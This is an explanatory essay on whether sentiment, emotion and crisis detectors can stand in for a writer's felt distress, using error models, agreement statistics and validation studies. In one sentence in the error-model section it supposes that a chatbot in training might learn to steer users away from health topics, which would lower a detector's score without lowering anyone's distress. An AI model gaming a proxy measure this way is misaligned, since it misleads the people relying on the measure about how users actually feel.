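# Can text sentiment and emotion detection stand in for felt distress?

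## What felt distress is and what a text detector reads

Sentiment analysis automatically scores writing by how positive or negative it is. Emotion detection scores it for named emotions such as sadness or fear, and crisis detection looks for signs that a writer may be in danger. Psychologists use these programs on diaries and essays, other researchers on social media, and chatbot companies on their users' conversations. A detector is any program that turns text into a sentiment, emotion or distress score, from a simple word counter to a large language model.

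People who use detectors often treat the score as a measure of how writers feel. *The Language of Well-Being*, a study of mood and everyday speech, lists several published papers whose only evidence of changing emotion was a count of emotion words. In one of them, Golder and Macy (2011) took the daily rise and fall of such words on Twitter as evidence that the body clock affects mood. The score here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly. A fair amount happens between the feeling and the score, and that determines how good the proxy is.

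### One message, three kinds of distress

A student comes home from her father's funeral, and a friend texts to ask how she is. She answers, "I'm fine, just tired. Don't worry about me."

Felt distress is the unpleasant state she experiences, whether or not she shows it, and hers is severe. Psychologists often place a feeling on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Her grief that evening is very unpleasant and low in arousal, whereas a panic attack would be about as unpleasant but high in arousal. Expressed distress is what her words convey about that state, which is some fatigue and a hint that someone might have reason to worry. Perceived distress is what a human or machine reader takes her words to convey. The friend, who knows about the funeral, thinks she says "fine" to hide her grief, while a stranger with only the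 text would see a tired person.

Researchers can collect all three separately. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked people for a social media post and the event behind it, then had them label the emotion the event caused and the emotion in the post. Other people then guessed their answers. Most work in the field measures only perception. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, which describes a large public contest in emotion detection, define their target as "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt" based on a short snippet. By that definition, a detector that returned nothing worse than fatigue for the student would be correct, since most strangers would believe the student was only tired.

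### From feeling to score in five steps

Five things have to happen to produce a score for the student's evening. She has to feel something, notice and name it, decide to show it, and put it into words, and then a detector has to read the words.

Bagdon and colleagues follow the psychologist Scherer, who holds that an emotion arises as a person appraises whether an event is new, whether it helps or harms her goals, and whether she can cope with it. These appraisals are personal, so one event can produce different emotions in different people. Some mourners feel a good deal of relief at a death after a long illness, and a detector that has learned to associate "funeral" with sadness will misread their feelings. Timing matters too, because a person may write about something days after it hurt.

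People can fail to notice or name their distress without wanting to hide it. Some people have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing their own feelings. If the student is one of them, she may notice a headache and heavy limbs and honestly say she is "just tired." A questionnaire would have the same limitation, which is a problem because detectors are usually checked against questionnaires.

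Then she decides what to show. Display norms are the shared rules about which feelings people may show, to whom and how strongly. She holds back to spare her friend, might tell her sister everything, and would probably tell her employer nothing. These norms can also lead people to overstate their distress, when an occasion calls for more grief than they feel. A person may also decide not to write at all.

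A writer who means to convey a feeling can still fail because of her wording. She may be writing in a second language, make a joke that falls flat, or use a phrase that only her family understands. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) examines a Japanese collection of posts in which the writer and three readers each labelled the emotions. It analyses sentences whose writers were angry but whose readers did not infer anger, and suggests that angry people may use such expressions without being aware of it.

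The detector receives only the student's words and perhaps some earlier messages, without the friend's knowledge of the funeral. A better detector can correct misreadings of the text, but it cannot in general recover what the student never wrote.

*The Language of Well-Being* distinguishes direct markers of emotion, such as "I'm so angry", from indirect ones, which are mentions of activities or thoughts that tend to go with a feeling, such as spending the evening with friends. Indirect markers are a partial way around the second and third steps, because the writer doesn't have to name the feeling or want to show it. But they are only associated with the feeling, so someone who mentions an evening with friends may still be miserable.

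### The kinds of detector and their output

The simplest detectors count words. The best known is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which psychologists have used since the 1990s. *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) illustrates the method with the line "It was a dark and stormy night". The program looks up "it" in its dictionary, adds one to the tallies for function words, pronouns and impersonal pronouns, then looks up each remaining word the same way. Human judges drew up the word lists for the emotion categories, and a word stayed on a list if two of three judges agreed. The output is the percentage of words in each category. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion.

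The student's message has eight words. A dictionary that lists "fine" as positive and "worry" as negative scores it 12.5% on each, and "don't" does not cancel "worry". Tausczik and Pennebaker acknowledge that programs like theirs ignore context, irony, sarcasm and idioms, and count "I'm mad about him" as anger. Short texts are also harder to score, because a single word changes this message's score by 12.5 percentage points but would change the 1,000-word speech's score by only 0.1.

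Developers of a trained classifier collect labelled texts and adjust the program until its output matches the labels as often as possible, rather than drawing up a word list in advance. In the contest that Muhammad and colleagues ran, systems had to mark each of six emotions (joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise, disgust) as present or absent, or grade its intensity from 0 to 3. Distress was not one of the six, so anyone who wants a distress score has to assemble one, say from sadness and fear, which means assuming a particular view of what distress is.

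The labels also determine what kind of distress the classifier learns to detect. In the contest, an emotion counted as present if at least two annotators chose it and the average rating was above 0.5, so the label records what annotators perceived. Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, compare the two largest collections available to them: GoEmotions, with 58,000 messages labelled by readers, and Vent, with 33 million labelled by their writers. A classifier trained on Vent gets closer to what the writer felt than one trained on GoEmotions, which learns what readers perceive, but it still learns only from the label the writer chose to attach.

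Crisis classifiers return a flag, which is narrower than a distress score. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, written with clinicians, that define the signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company then estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and separately the share of messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A newer OpenAI system uses "safety summaries" of earlier context to detect warning signs across conversations as well as within one. The student is in great pain but, as far as anyone can tell, in no danger, so a crisis classifier that did not flag her message would be working as intended.

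Finally, a user can ask a general-purpose language model to rate a text. The output takes whatever form the prompt requests, such as a label, a number from 1 to 5, or a paragraph. Bagdon and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, without giving it examples, to name the emotion in each post and, separately, to rate 21 aspects of how the author had appraised the event. They ran every prompt three times and shuffled the order of the options in case it affected the answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), an examination of language models as judges, distinguishes random measurement error from systematic error. Repetition helps only with random error, since a model that consistently misreads understatement will misread it in all three runs.

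### A model of the score

A short equation makes it easier to say which error is which:

S = a + bD + cX + e

S is the score and D is felt distress. X is everything else that influences the text, such as topic, audience, dialect or sense of humour, and e is noise. The baseline a is the score when D and X are both zero. The number b is how many points the score rises for each extra unit of distress, and c is the equivalent number for X.

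Epidemiologists use equations of this form for things they cannot easily observe. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *mecor*, give the example of waist circumference, an inexpensive stand-in for the fat around the organs, which costs more to measure. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) adds a variable that affects the measured value directly rather than through the true value, as the term cX does here. The coefficients b and c also correspond to two questions that Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, ask of any measure of something unobservable: whether it captures what it claims to, which requires a sufficiently large b, and whether it inadvertently captures something else, as it does when c is large.

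Suppose felt distress runs from 0 to 10, a is 10, b is 5, and we ignore X. A person at 7 then scores 10 + 5 × 7 = 45 on average. Random noise pushes the scores of individual messages above or below 45, and averaging more messages reduces its effect. If the noise is typically 10 points, the average of 25 messages is off by about 2, provided the errors are independent. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe food diary errors that are specific to a person and recur in every entry. The same problem arises when a detector scores someone who always grumbles in writing.

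Shift error means that a group's scores are higher or lower than other people's at the same level of distress. Suppose a is 25 for speakers of some dialect because the detector treats a few of their everyday words as negative. A speaker at distress 4 then scores 45, the same as someone outside the group at distress 7.

A slope error means that a group's scores respond less to a change in distress. Suppose b is 2 for people who play down their distress. They score 10 when calm, like everybody else, so checking calm people would not reveal the error. At maximum distress they score 30, so an alarm set at 45 never sounds for them. Adding a constant corrects a shift error if we know who belongs to the group. A slope error is harder to correct because estimating distress from a score means dividing by b, which also divides the noise by b. Ten points of noise amount to 2 units of distress when b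 is 5, and to 5 units when b is 2.

The error from the cX term is easy to miss. If people happen to write about their health mostly when they are low, a detector that responds to medical vocabulary will agree with felt distress fairly well. The error will show only when medical vocabulary and distress stop occurring together, as when doctors write about their work. The same would happen if a chatbot in training learned to steer users away from the topic of health, since that would lower cX and leave D unchanged.

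The equation doesn't cover missing text, because a person who writes nothing has no S. Suppose someone's distress over a week is 3, 3, 4, 8, 9, 4 and 4, and she writes nothing on the two worst days. Her true average is 5, but a detector with none of the other errors would report 3.6, the average of the five days with text.

### Measuring agreement

Testing a detector requires a measure of feeling to check it against, called the criterion, and a statistic for how well the two agree. Different statistics measure different aspects of agreement, so a detector can do well on one and badly on another.

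Correlation (Pearson's r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on where the line starts or how steep it is, so it stays the same if a detector's scores are all off by the same amount or the same factor. If four writers report distress of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the detector returns 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, although every score is half the reported distress.

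Noise lowers the correlation between a detector's scores and felt distress, including noise in the questionnaire used as the criterion. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* sets out the standard result that random error in the variable one predicts from weakens both the correlation and the slope, b. The slope is multiplied by the ratio of true variance to observed variance. If felt distress has a variance of 4 and the questionnaire adds noise with a variance of 1, the ratio is 0.8, and a detector with a true b of 5 will appear to have a b of 4. Some of a detector's apparent slope error may come from the questionnaire.

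The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) measures whether two sets of scores match in value as well as in pattern. It equals twice their covariance (how far they vary together) divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. For the four writers, the CCC is 5 divided by 12.5, or 0.4, although the correlation is 1. The CCC makes sense only when the detector and the criterion use the same scale.

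Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as distressed or not, after discounting agreement by luck. Suppose the writers of 100 messages label 10 as distressed, the detector flags 10, and 5 messages are on both lists. The writers and the detector agree on 90 messages, the 5 that both call distressed and the 85 that neither does. Two raters who each picked 10 at random would agree on 82 on average. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance (90 − 82 = 8) by the most that was possible (100 − 82 = 18), which gives about 0.44. A detector that never flagged a message would also agree with the writers on 90, but its kappa would be zero. Contests like the one Muhammad and colleagues ran often report an F1 score instead, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases that the detector finds. In this example both shares are one half, so F1 is also one half.

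All of these depend on whether the comparison is between people or within one person. Between-person agreement means that the score separates distressed people from others. Within-person agreement means that it follows one person's ups and downs. Testing this takes repeated measurements, usually by experience sampling, which is asking people several times a day how they feel at that moment. *The Language of Well-Being* argues that a measure has to be validated at the level where it will be used. Suppose Ana's distress over three days is 6, 7 and 8, and her scores are 62, 60 and 58. Ben's distress is 1, 2 and 3, and his scores are 22, 20 and 18. Across all six days the correlation is 0.92, because Ana is more distressed than Ben and her writing reflects it. Within each of them it is −1. A service could use this detector to choose which of the two to contact, but not to notice when Ana gets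 worse, because her scores fall as her distress rises.

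## Choosing what to check the detector against

Nobody can observe felt distress directly, so every criterion for checking a detector is also a proxy with its own errors. Researchers mostly use one of five criteria: a rating the writer gives at the time, a symptom questionnaire, a clinical interview, membership of an online forum, or labels that readers attach to the text. These would give quite different results for a student who came home from her father's funeral and wrote "I'm fine, just tired".

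| Criterion | What it records | Period it covers | Likely result for the student that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary self-report | Her rating of her own feelings when her phone prompts her | Minutes | Severe distress, if she answers |
| Symptom questionnaire | How often or how strongly she has had certain symptoms | Usually a few weeks | Somewhat raised, because it averages in the days before he died |
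| Clinical interview | Whether she meets the definition of a disorder | Weeks or longer | Probably no diagnosis so soon |
| Forum membership | Where she posts | None in particular | Nothing, since she sent a private text |
| Reader labels | What strangers infer from her words | The text alone | Tired |

### Asking the writer

Momentary self-report, which researchers collect by experience sampling, comes closest to felt distress because people rate their state while they are in it. In *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing*, de Vries and Bartels (2025) sent 1,086 members of a Dutch twin register eight short phone surveys a day for a week. Each time, people rated from 1 to 10 how stressed, afraid, irritated and down they felt. The average of the four ratings was their score for negative affect, meaning unpleasant mood and emotion.

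The average participant answered about 36 of the 56 surveys. If people ignore their phones when they feel worst, the ratings and the text will have gaps on the same evenings, and a detector could agree well with the ratings even if both missed a crisis. De Vries and Bartels also excluded people with a diagnosed disorder, and average negative affect was only 2.3 out of 10. That suits a study of ordinary mood, but a detector that did well on this group would have been tested on very little severe distress.

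A questionnaire covers a longer period and relies more on memory. The Beck Depression Inventory, one of the best known, has 21 items about the past two weeks and is scored from 0 to 63. Some items concern sleep and appetite, so two people with quite different feelings can get the same score.

Momentary mood ratings and questionnaires are not interchangeable. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* (Rohde, Homan and colleagues, 2026) compared 93 Swiss students' phone ratings from the first day of a study with questionnaires they had filled in beforehand. Ratings of "sad" correlated at only 0.25 with the Beck total, and ratings of "lonely" at 0.11. The highest correlation between any phone item and any questionnaire was 0.48, between "anxious" and a measure of general proneness to anxiety. Rohde and colleagues expected modest correlations, since a day's mood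 and two weeks of symptoms are different things. The sample probably lowered them further, because it left out students who reported a psychiatric disorder, and correlations shrink when everyone is fairly similar. Oddly, students who rated themselves happier on the first day scored slightly higher on the questionnaire for negative affect (a correlation of 0.21). These are reasons not to rely on the exact numbers, but a detector that agrees with a depression questionnaire still needs a separate test against momentary feeling.

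In a clinical interview, a trained interviewer checks a person's symptoms against the definition of a disorder and follows up on vague answers. A diagnosis of major depression, for instance, requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks. The follow-up questions can correct misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss, but interviews are expensive, and their main result is a category. People with a diagnosis aren't always distressed, and someone can be in severe distress without one. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) make a similar point in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* about a well-known collection of interviews for studying distress. Its labels cover disorders such as depression and post-traumatic stress, not emotional states in general.

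Studies with clinical labels are also fairly rare. Omnicuris, an education site for doctors, summarises a 2026 meta-analysis of programs that estimate depression from text. The reviewers started with 3,067 articles and ended with 15 models from 11 studies that used standard clinical labels. The pooled effect size was 0.605, which is large by the usual conventions. This is good evidence that text carries information about who is depressed, but it doesn't show whether a score would track how one depressed person feels over a week.

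The right measure to check a detector against depends on what the detector is for. A university deciding which students to offer counselling could reasonably use a questionnaire or an interview. A chatbot company that wants to notice when a user is having a bad evening needs several momentary ratings from each person, because it is claiming that its detector follows changes in each person's distress over time.

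### Forum membership and the 96% classifier

Both kinds of study need people to answer questions. It is much easier to collect posts from a forum about depression and a forum about something else, then label each post by its forum. Georgia CEO's *Georgia State Study* (2025), a news report, describes a classifier that applied linguists Youngmeen Kim and Ute Römer-Barron built from 40,000 Reddit posts, some from r/depression and the rest from r/relationship_advice. The report gives the classifier's accuracy in spotting depression as 96%.

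The forums supplied the labels, so 96% is the share of posts that the classifier assigned to the right forum. Where people post is a loose guide to how they feel. Some people who post on r/depression may have recovered and want to encourage others, or may be asking on behalf of a brother. Someone who posts on r/relationship_advice may be distressed because her husband has just left. Kim and Römer-Barron found phrases such as "I don't know what to do" more often on the depression forum, but the woman whose husband left could easily have written that too.

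Suppose 70% of the posts on r/depression come from people in severe distress at the time, compared with 30% on the other forum. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to distress, its forum labels will match the writers' distress for 0.96 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.3, or about 68% of posts. A classifier that always picked the right forum would reach 70%, so almost all of the mismatches would come from using the forum as the criterion, and improving the classifier could hardly reduce them.

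Topic makes this worse. In the equation from the previous section, cX stands for everything other than distress that moves the score, and comparing two forums ties topic to the label by design. A classifier can do very well by learning that people on one forum discuss medication. Kim and Römer-Barron were not trying to diagnose anyone, but they think their method could help build early warning systems. Such a system would have to read people who haven't sorted themselves by forum, and a patient complaining about a pharmacy might look much like a patient in despair.

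Researchers have tried to improve on this by changing the detector. Van Steen (2026), in *Cognitive-Linguistic Indicators of Depression in Online Communities*, starts from a psychological theory of depression and adds features that it predicts, such as first-person pronouns and absolutist words. The theory gives a reason to expect these features to accompany depression, but the posts are still labeled by whether they come from depression-related or control communities. Dartmouth's *AI Model Detects Mental Disorders Based on Web Posts* (2022) describes a model that maps changes in users' emotions instead of the content of their posts, and that held up better over time whatever the topic. This should reduce c, but only a better criterion can show whether the score tracks feeling.

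Other researchers label users as depressed if they mention a diagnosis, and compare them with users picked at random. A stated diagnosis is better evidence of depression than the forum someone posts in, but the comparison group will include some depressed people who never mentioned a diagnosis. The label also applies to everything a user writes, so a cheerful post about a dog counts as a depressed post. A better test would use only posts from r/depression, ask the writers how they felt when they posted, and check whether the detector's score distinguishes posts written at worse moments from those written at better ones.

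### Labels from readers

Most emotion datasets take their labels from readers, because it is easy to show a message to several strangers and keep the majority label. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, examined this practice by collecting labels from the writers too. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who supplied 729 of their own posts from the past year and ticked every emotion each post expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of those. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

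Agreement between the writers and the majority verdict of the readers or models was poor, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, counts rare emotions as much as common ones. It was 0.32 for readers similar to the writer, 0.28 for dissimilar readers and 0.40 for the models. In at least half of the posts compared, the majority verdict of the dissimilar readers included none of the emotions the writer had ticked.

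The models did better mainly because they found more of the writers' emotions, 50% on average against 29% for similar readers. Only about 38% of the emotions that either group picked were ones the writer had chosen, so the models were no more precise. On grief and sadness, the labels closest to distress, similar readers did about as well as the models or better. Newer models might well improve on these results. But giving these models the writer's age, gender and race hardly helped, since much of what was missing concerned the particular person and situation. One writer, for example, used a smiley when introducing a pet dove called Toki, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

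Having 27 emotions to choose from lowers the study's figures, because a reader who picks "joy" when the writer picked "excitement" gets no credit, although a sentiment score would treat the two alike. But the figures are higher than they would be for felt emotion, because the writers labelled what their posts expressed, and Li and colleagues did not ask what they had felt. If the student had posted a cheerful photo from the funeral lunch, she could truthfully have labelled it "joy", and a reader who chose "joy" would have been right. The study measures how much expressed distress readers fail to perceive. It can't detect distress that a person fails to notice or decides to hide.

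Labat and colleagues studied a setting closer to a chatbot's. They had 179 Dutch speakers play customers in written chats with what seemed to be an automated agent, though student workers were typing the replies and steering each chat towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Afterwards the participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first chat, and three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.61 among the annotators and averaged 0.21 between an annotator and the writer.

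Gratitude shows how this can happen. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it (0.96), presumably because customers wrote "thank you". But of the messages that either the writer or an annotator labelled as grateful, the two agreed on only 28%, and the annotator alone chose the label for 56%. People say thank you to end a conversation. Fear showed the opposite pattern, with only the writer reporting it in more than 70% of cases. That error is more worrying for anyone who wants to detect distress.

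The gap between 0.61 and 0.21 overstates the problem somewhat. Two of the three annotators had played the automated agent and the third was the study's lead author, so they shared training that the participants lacked. The participants were also acting out complaints that someone else had written, and they labelled their messages only after finishing all twelve chats. Still, Labat and colleagues cite earlier work in which people described events from their own lives, and readers again agreed more with one another than with the writers about how the writers had appraised those events.

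### From readers' labels to the writer's feelings

Bad labels might matter less if training on a very large number of them averaged out the readers' mistakes. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested something close to this with speech in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on part of a collection of about 150,000 podcast clips that observers had rated for valence and arousal, then tried them on recordings whose speakers had rated themselves. Some models used only transcripts, so the results bear on text, although people speak and write differently.

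In the MuSE collection, people gave short monologues and rated their feelings straight afterwards. The two transcript-only models matched outside observers' valence ratings with a CCC of 0.62 to 0.64, and the speakers' own ratings with a CCC of 0.31 to 0.32. For arousal, agreement with the speakers was close to zero in every version of the models. The observers' ratings matched the speakers' no better, at about 0.30 for valence and slightly below zero for arousal. The models had learned to rate as observers do, and shared their inability to judge the speakers' arousal. Arousal matters for distress because it separates panic from exhausted grief.

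In the second collection, IEMOCAP, observers and speakers agreed much more closely, at 0.78 on valence and 0.56 on arousal. But the speakers were acting, and they rated themselves later, while watching the recording. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that the delay explains the higher agreement. People who watch themselves on video can see the same frown that an observer sees. This procedure would make any detector look better simply by moving the criterion from felt distress towards perceived distress.

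El-Tawil and colleagues also found an exception to the poor results. They used a language model, gpt-oss-20B, to rate from 1 to 5 how personally significant each passage was to its speaker. On passages rated 5, agreement between the model's valence estimates and the speakers' ratings was 0.8 in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP. On passages rated 1 or 2, it was near zero in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP. People's words seem to follow their feelings much more closely when they talk about something that matters to them.

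This is probably right to some extent, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand. There is also a statistical reason to expect some improvement. If the most significant passages are about weddings and bereavements, their valence will vary widely, and agreement tends to be higher when there is more variation to match. El-Tawil and colleagues report that significance and valence hardly correlate (0.01 and −0.14), but that check would miss a pattern in which significant passages cluster at both extremes of valence. In any case, the significance rating comes from the words, so a program that read "just tired" could not tell how much the funeral mattered to the student.

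### Why agreement among readers doesn't settle it

Developers often defend reader labels by showing that the readers agree. Agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but strangers who read the student's message could all be wrong in the same way.

Language models can also agree with one another and be wrong. Farida Said and Jeanne Villaneau (in Bagdon, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of Computational Affective Science (CAS) @ LREC 2026*) had several models label what French-speaking children said about their parents' roles. A statistical method that infers each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others put GPT-5.2 at 90.7% for valence, but its accuracy against human experts' labels was 71.0%. The models tended to label emotional remarks as neutral, so the method counted a shared mistake as a sign of accuracy. Even the 71.0% measures perceived feeling, since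 the experts were also interpreting what the children had said.

It is possible to work out how much a good match with readers reveals about feeling. Let p be the correlation between a detector's scores and the readers' labels, and q the correlation between the readers' labels and felt distress. The correlation between the scores and felt distress must then lie within this range:

pq ± √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

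Suppose p is 0.9, which would be excellent, and q is 0.3. The range is then 0.27 ± 0.42, or roughly −0.15 to 0.69, so the detector could be fairly good, or its scores could even fall slightly as distress rises. Even with p at 0.9, 19% of the variation in the scores is unrelated to the readers' labels, and that part could rise or fall with distress. If q were also 0.9, the range would be 0.62 to 1, and agreement with the readers' labels would be decent evidence that the detector tracks what the writer feels. Reader labels could therefore stand in for feeling if someone first showed that readers track feeling closely, but on the evidence from Li, Labat, El-Tawil and their colleagues, readers usually don't.

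Reader labels are a good criterion for perceived distress. A moderator who wants to know which posts will alarm other users should check a detector against other users' labels. Plentiful reader labels can also be useful for training, as long as the developer keeps a set of writers' own reports for the final test.

### The objection that writers are wrong too

Self-reports of emotion can be wrong because people misremember, click carelessly, give answers that make them look good, or can't name what they feel. Li and colleagues found a number of posts that the writer had marked "neutral" although the wording was plainly emotional. They take this as a sign that emotional language needn't reflect an inner state, but some of those writers may have been in a hurry. Li and colleagues also say that nobody can verify from outside whether a writer's label is faithful, and they kept the doubtful labels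 in their data. If so, it seems arbitrary to call a disagreement between writer and reader the reader's mistake.

One reply is that the student and the reader start from different information. The student knows about the funeral, what she decided not to write and how her chest feels, while the reader has only her short message. Her own rating can be wrong if she fails to notice her feelings or prefers not to admit them to a researcher. Both problems also affect what she writes, so they can make a reader's label wrong too, and her choice of words and the reader's interpretation can add further errors. A close friend with years of context may occasionally see her distress before she does, but dataset annotators are strangers.

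In MuSE, a model matched speakers' self-ratings at 0.8 on personally significant content, which is some evidence that self-reports contain more than noise. If the speakers had been rating themselves more or less at random, no model could have matched them that closely on any sizeable set of passages. This evidence is subject to the reservations about how the researchers picked out that content.

The objection is a good reason not to treat any single self-report as the truth. It makes sense to use several criteria with different weaknesses instead. Questionnaires rely on memory and momentary ratings have gaps when people miss prompts, so agreement with both is stronger evidence for a detector than agreement with either alone. Adding more strangers to a reader panel doesn't help in the same way, because they all lack the same information.

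### Correcting for a noisy criterion

Random error in self-report is easier to deal with because researchers can estimate its size. The previous section used the ratio of true variance to observed variance, which psychologists call reliability, to show how a noisy questionnaire flattens a slope. Reliability ranges from 0, when all the observed variance is random error, to 1, when none of it is.

Independent noise in two measures doesn't change their covariance on average, but it does make each of them vary more. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, it shrinks:

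observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the detector × reliability of the criterion)

The attenuation formula estimates how much measurement noise lowers a correlation. De Vries and Bartels give a reliability of 0.68 for changes in negative affect within a person. Suppose the detector has a reliability of 0.80, which a developer could estimate by splitting each person's messages from the same hour into two halves and comparing their scores. Even if the detector tracked feeling perfectly apart from its noise, the observed correlation would be the square root of 0.68 × 0.80, or about 0.74. An observed correlation of 0.30 then corresponds to 0.30 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.41, after correcting for noise.

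Users get the detector's scores with the noise still in them, so an estimate of how well those scores track feeling should correct only for noise in the criterion. This gives 0.30 ÷ √0.68, or about 0.36. The 0.41 indicates what the detector might achieve if it had much more text from each moment. Both correlations are low, since even 0.41 means that the detector accounts for only about 17% of the variation in feeling.

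The correction also widens the uncertainty. If the observed correlation in a small study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, the corrected one could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.54. The reliability also has to suit the question. For differences between people, de Vries and Bartels report a reliability of 0.80 instead of 0.68, so the same observed 0.30 would become 0.375. Reliability would probably differ again in a group with more severe distress. The formula applies to correlations, so it can't rescale a kappa or El-Tawil and colleagues' CCC of 0.3, which also reflects differences in level and spread.

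The attenuation formula can help identify correlations that are too high. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.68, even a detector with no noise should reach a correlation of at most √0.68, or about 0.82. A reported correlation of 0.90 reflects either luck or errors that the detector and the criterion share. Shared errors are a serious possibility because the same person writes the messages and fills in the ratings. Suppose that evening the student tells her friend she is only tired, then moves her slider to 3 out of 10 because she doesn't want to make a fuss. The detector's low score will match her rating. If people often play down their distress in both places, the observed correlation will rise, and correcting it for attenuation will raise it further because the formula assumes that the errors are independent.

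## Measuring agreement with what writers report feeling

Researchers who compare detector scores with writers' own ratings find correlations from zero to very strong. Much of the difference comes from whether they compare groups or individuals, because scores can track a community's overall mood without tracking any one member's. The source of the text also matters, since an answer to "How are you feeling?" gives a detector much more information about the writer's feelings than a post about her weekend.

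### Emotion words and one person's ups and downs

Most claims from mood-tracking software are about one person over time, and few researchers have tested them directly. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) did so with Facebook posts in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*. In four experience-sampling studies of 311 young adults in total, they counted the emotion words in participants' posts and collected repeated reports of mood through the day. The word counts and the reported moods did not predict each other.

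Kross and colleagues also had human judges rate the emotion in the same Facebook posts, and those ratings predicted how the writers felt in every analysis. The posts therefore contained information about the writers' feelings that the word counts missed, so the word counts' poor performance can't be explained just by people hiding their real feelings on Facebook.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, whose readers often picked none of the emotions the writer had picked. Those readers had to choose the right emotions from a list of 27, while the Facebook judges only had to give different ratings to posts from better and worse moments. A judge who read every post as slightly too cheerful would still have done well. A consistent relationship can also be weak. The judges' success shows that posts contain some trace of momentary feeling, but a reader's rating could still be a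 poor substitute for the writer's.

More data can make a weak relationship statistically significant without making it a usable measure of mood. In simulations by Kross and colleagues, the relationship between emotion words and mood became significant as the number of observations grew, but in three of their six models it ran in the opposite direction to the one theory predicts. With 10,000 observations, a correlation of 0.02 is significant by the usual test, although it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in mood.

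*The Language of Well-Being* reports a similar test on everyday speech. For a week, 185 American students wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every nine and a half minutes, and four times a day they rated the emotions they had felt in the past hour. The researchers matched each rating with transcripts of what the student had said in the surrounding three hours, an average of 177 words, for a total of 1,579 pairs. Assistants also listened to the recordings from the rated hour and judged how the student seemed to feel. To compare students with one another, the researchers averaged each student's data over the whole period, using a larger group of up to 248.

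| Compared with students' own ratings | Positive emotion, within a student | Negative emotion, within a student | Positive emotion, between students | Negative emotion, between students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching emotion words (LIWC) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Number of words spoken | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Observers who heard the recordings | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The figures can be read roughly as correlations. Those for emotion words are all about zero, and the study was large enough to make that result informative. The 95% confidence intervals for the two within-person figures reach only 0.05 and 0.07, and even 0.07 would account for about half a percent of the variation in how a student felt. The result stayed the same when the researchers tried different minimum amounts of speech and different ways of averaging it.

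The vocabulary explains much of this. In these transcripts, the most common "positive emotion" words were "ok", "good", "alright" and "thank", and the most common "sadness" word was "sorry". People say these words all the time without feeling much. Even counting "sorry", sadness words averaged only about 0.5 per three-hour block. *The Language of Well-Being* also cites a check in which three people read 1,000 LIWC emotion words in their original sentences and judged that about 30% gave the wrong signal.

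The observers did better, but they could hear tone of voice, so their results are weak evidence about text. The results give a rough idea of how much an attentive stranger can pick up from three minutes of audio. Even with sound, agreement on negative emotion (0.16) was less than half of that on positive emotion (0.37), which is discouraging for detecting distress. Observers also tracked changes in a student's emotions better than they ranked students against one another. That may be because different assistants rated different students, so a generous rater could make a student look happier than others.

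Students felt better when they talked more, and the number of words they spoke tracked their mood better than any of the emotion categories. Across all of their ratings for the week, these students averaged 3.46 out of 5 for positive emotion, compared with 3.62 in the ratings that came with enough speech to analyse. Negative emotion was slightly lower in those ratings, at 2.08 against 2.15. Because moments with too little speech are left out, a detector that uses only transcripts would have sampled these students at slightly happier moments than usual. On social media the bias could go the other way, because people may post when they are alone and miserable.

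### Films and diaries

Word counts have done better in the laboratory. Kahn, Tobin and colleagues (2007) ran three experiments for *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*. In the first, people wrote about sad or amusing memories. In the other two, they watched film clips chosen to make them sad or amused, then described their reactions. The counts of emotion words differed between the groups as expected, and Kahn and colleagues concluded that the word-counting program, LIWC, validly measures the verbal expression of emotion.

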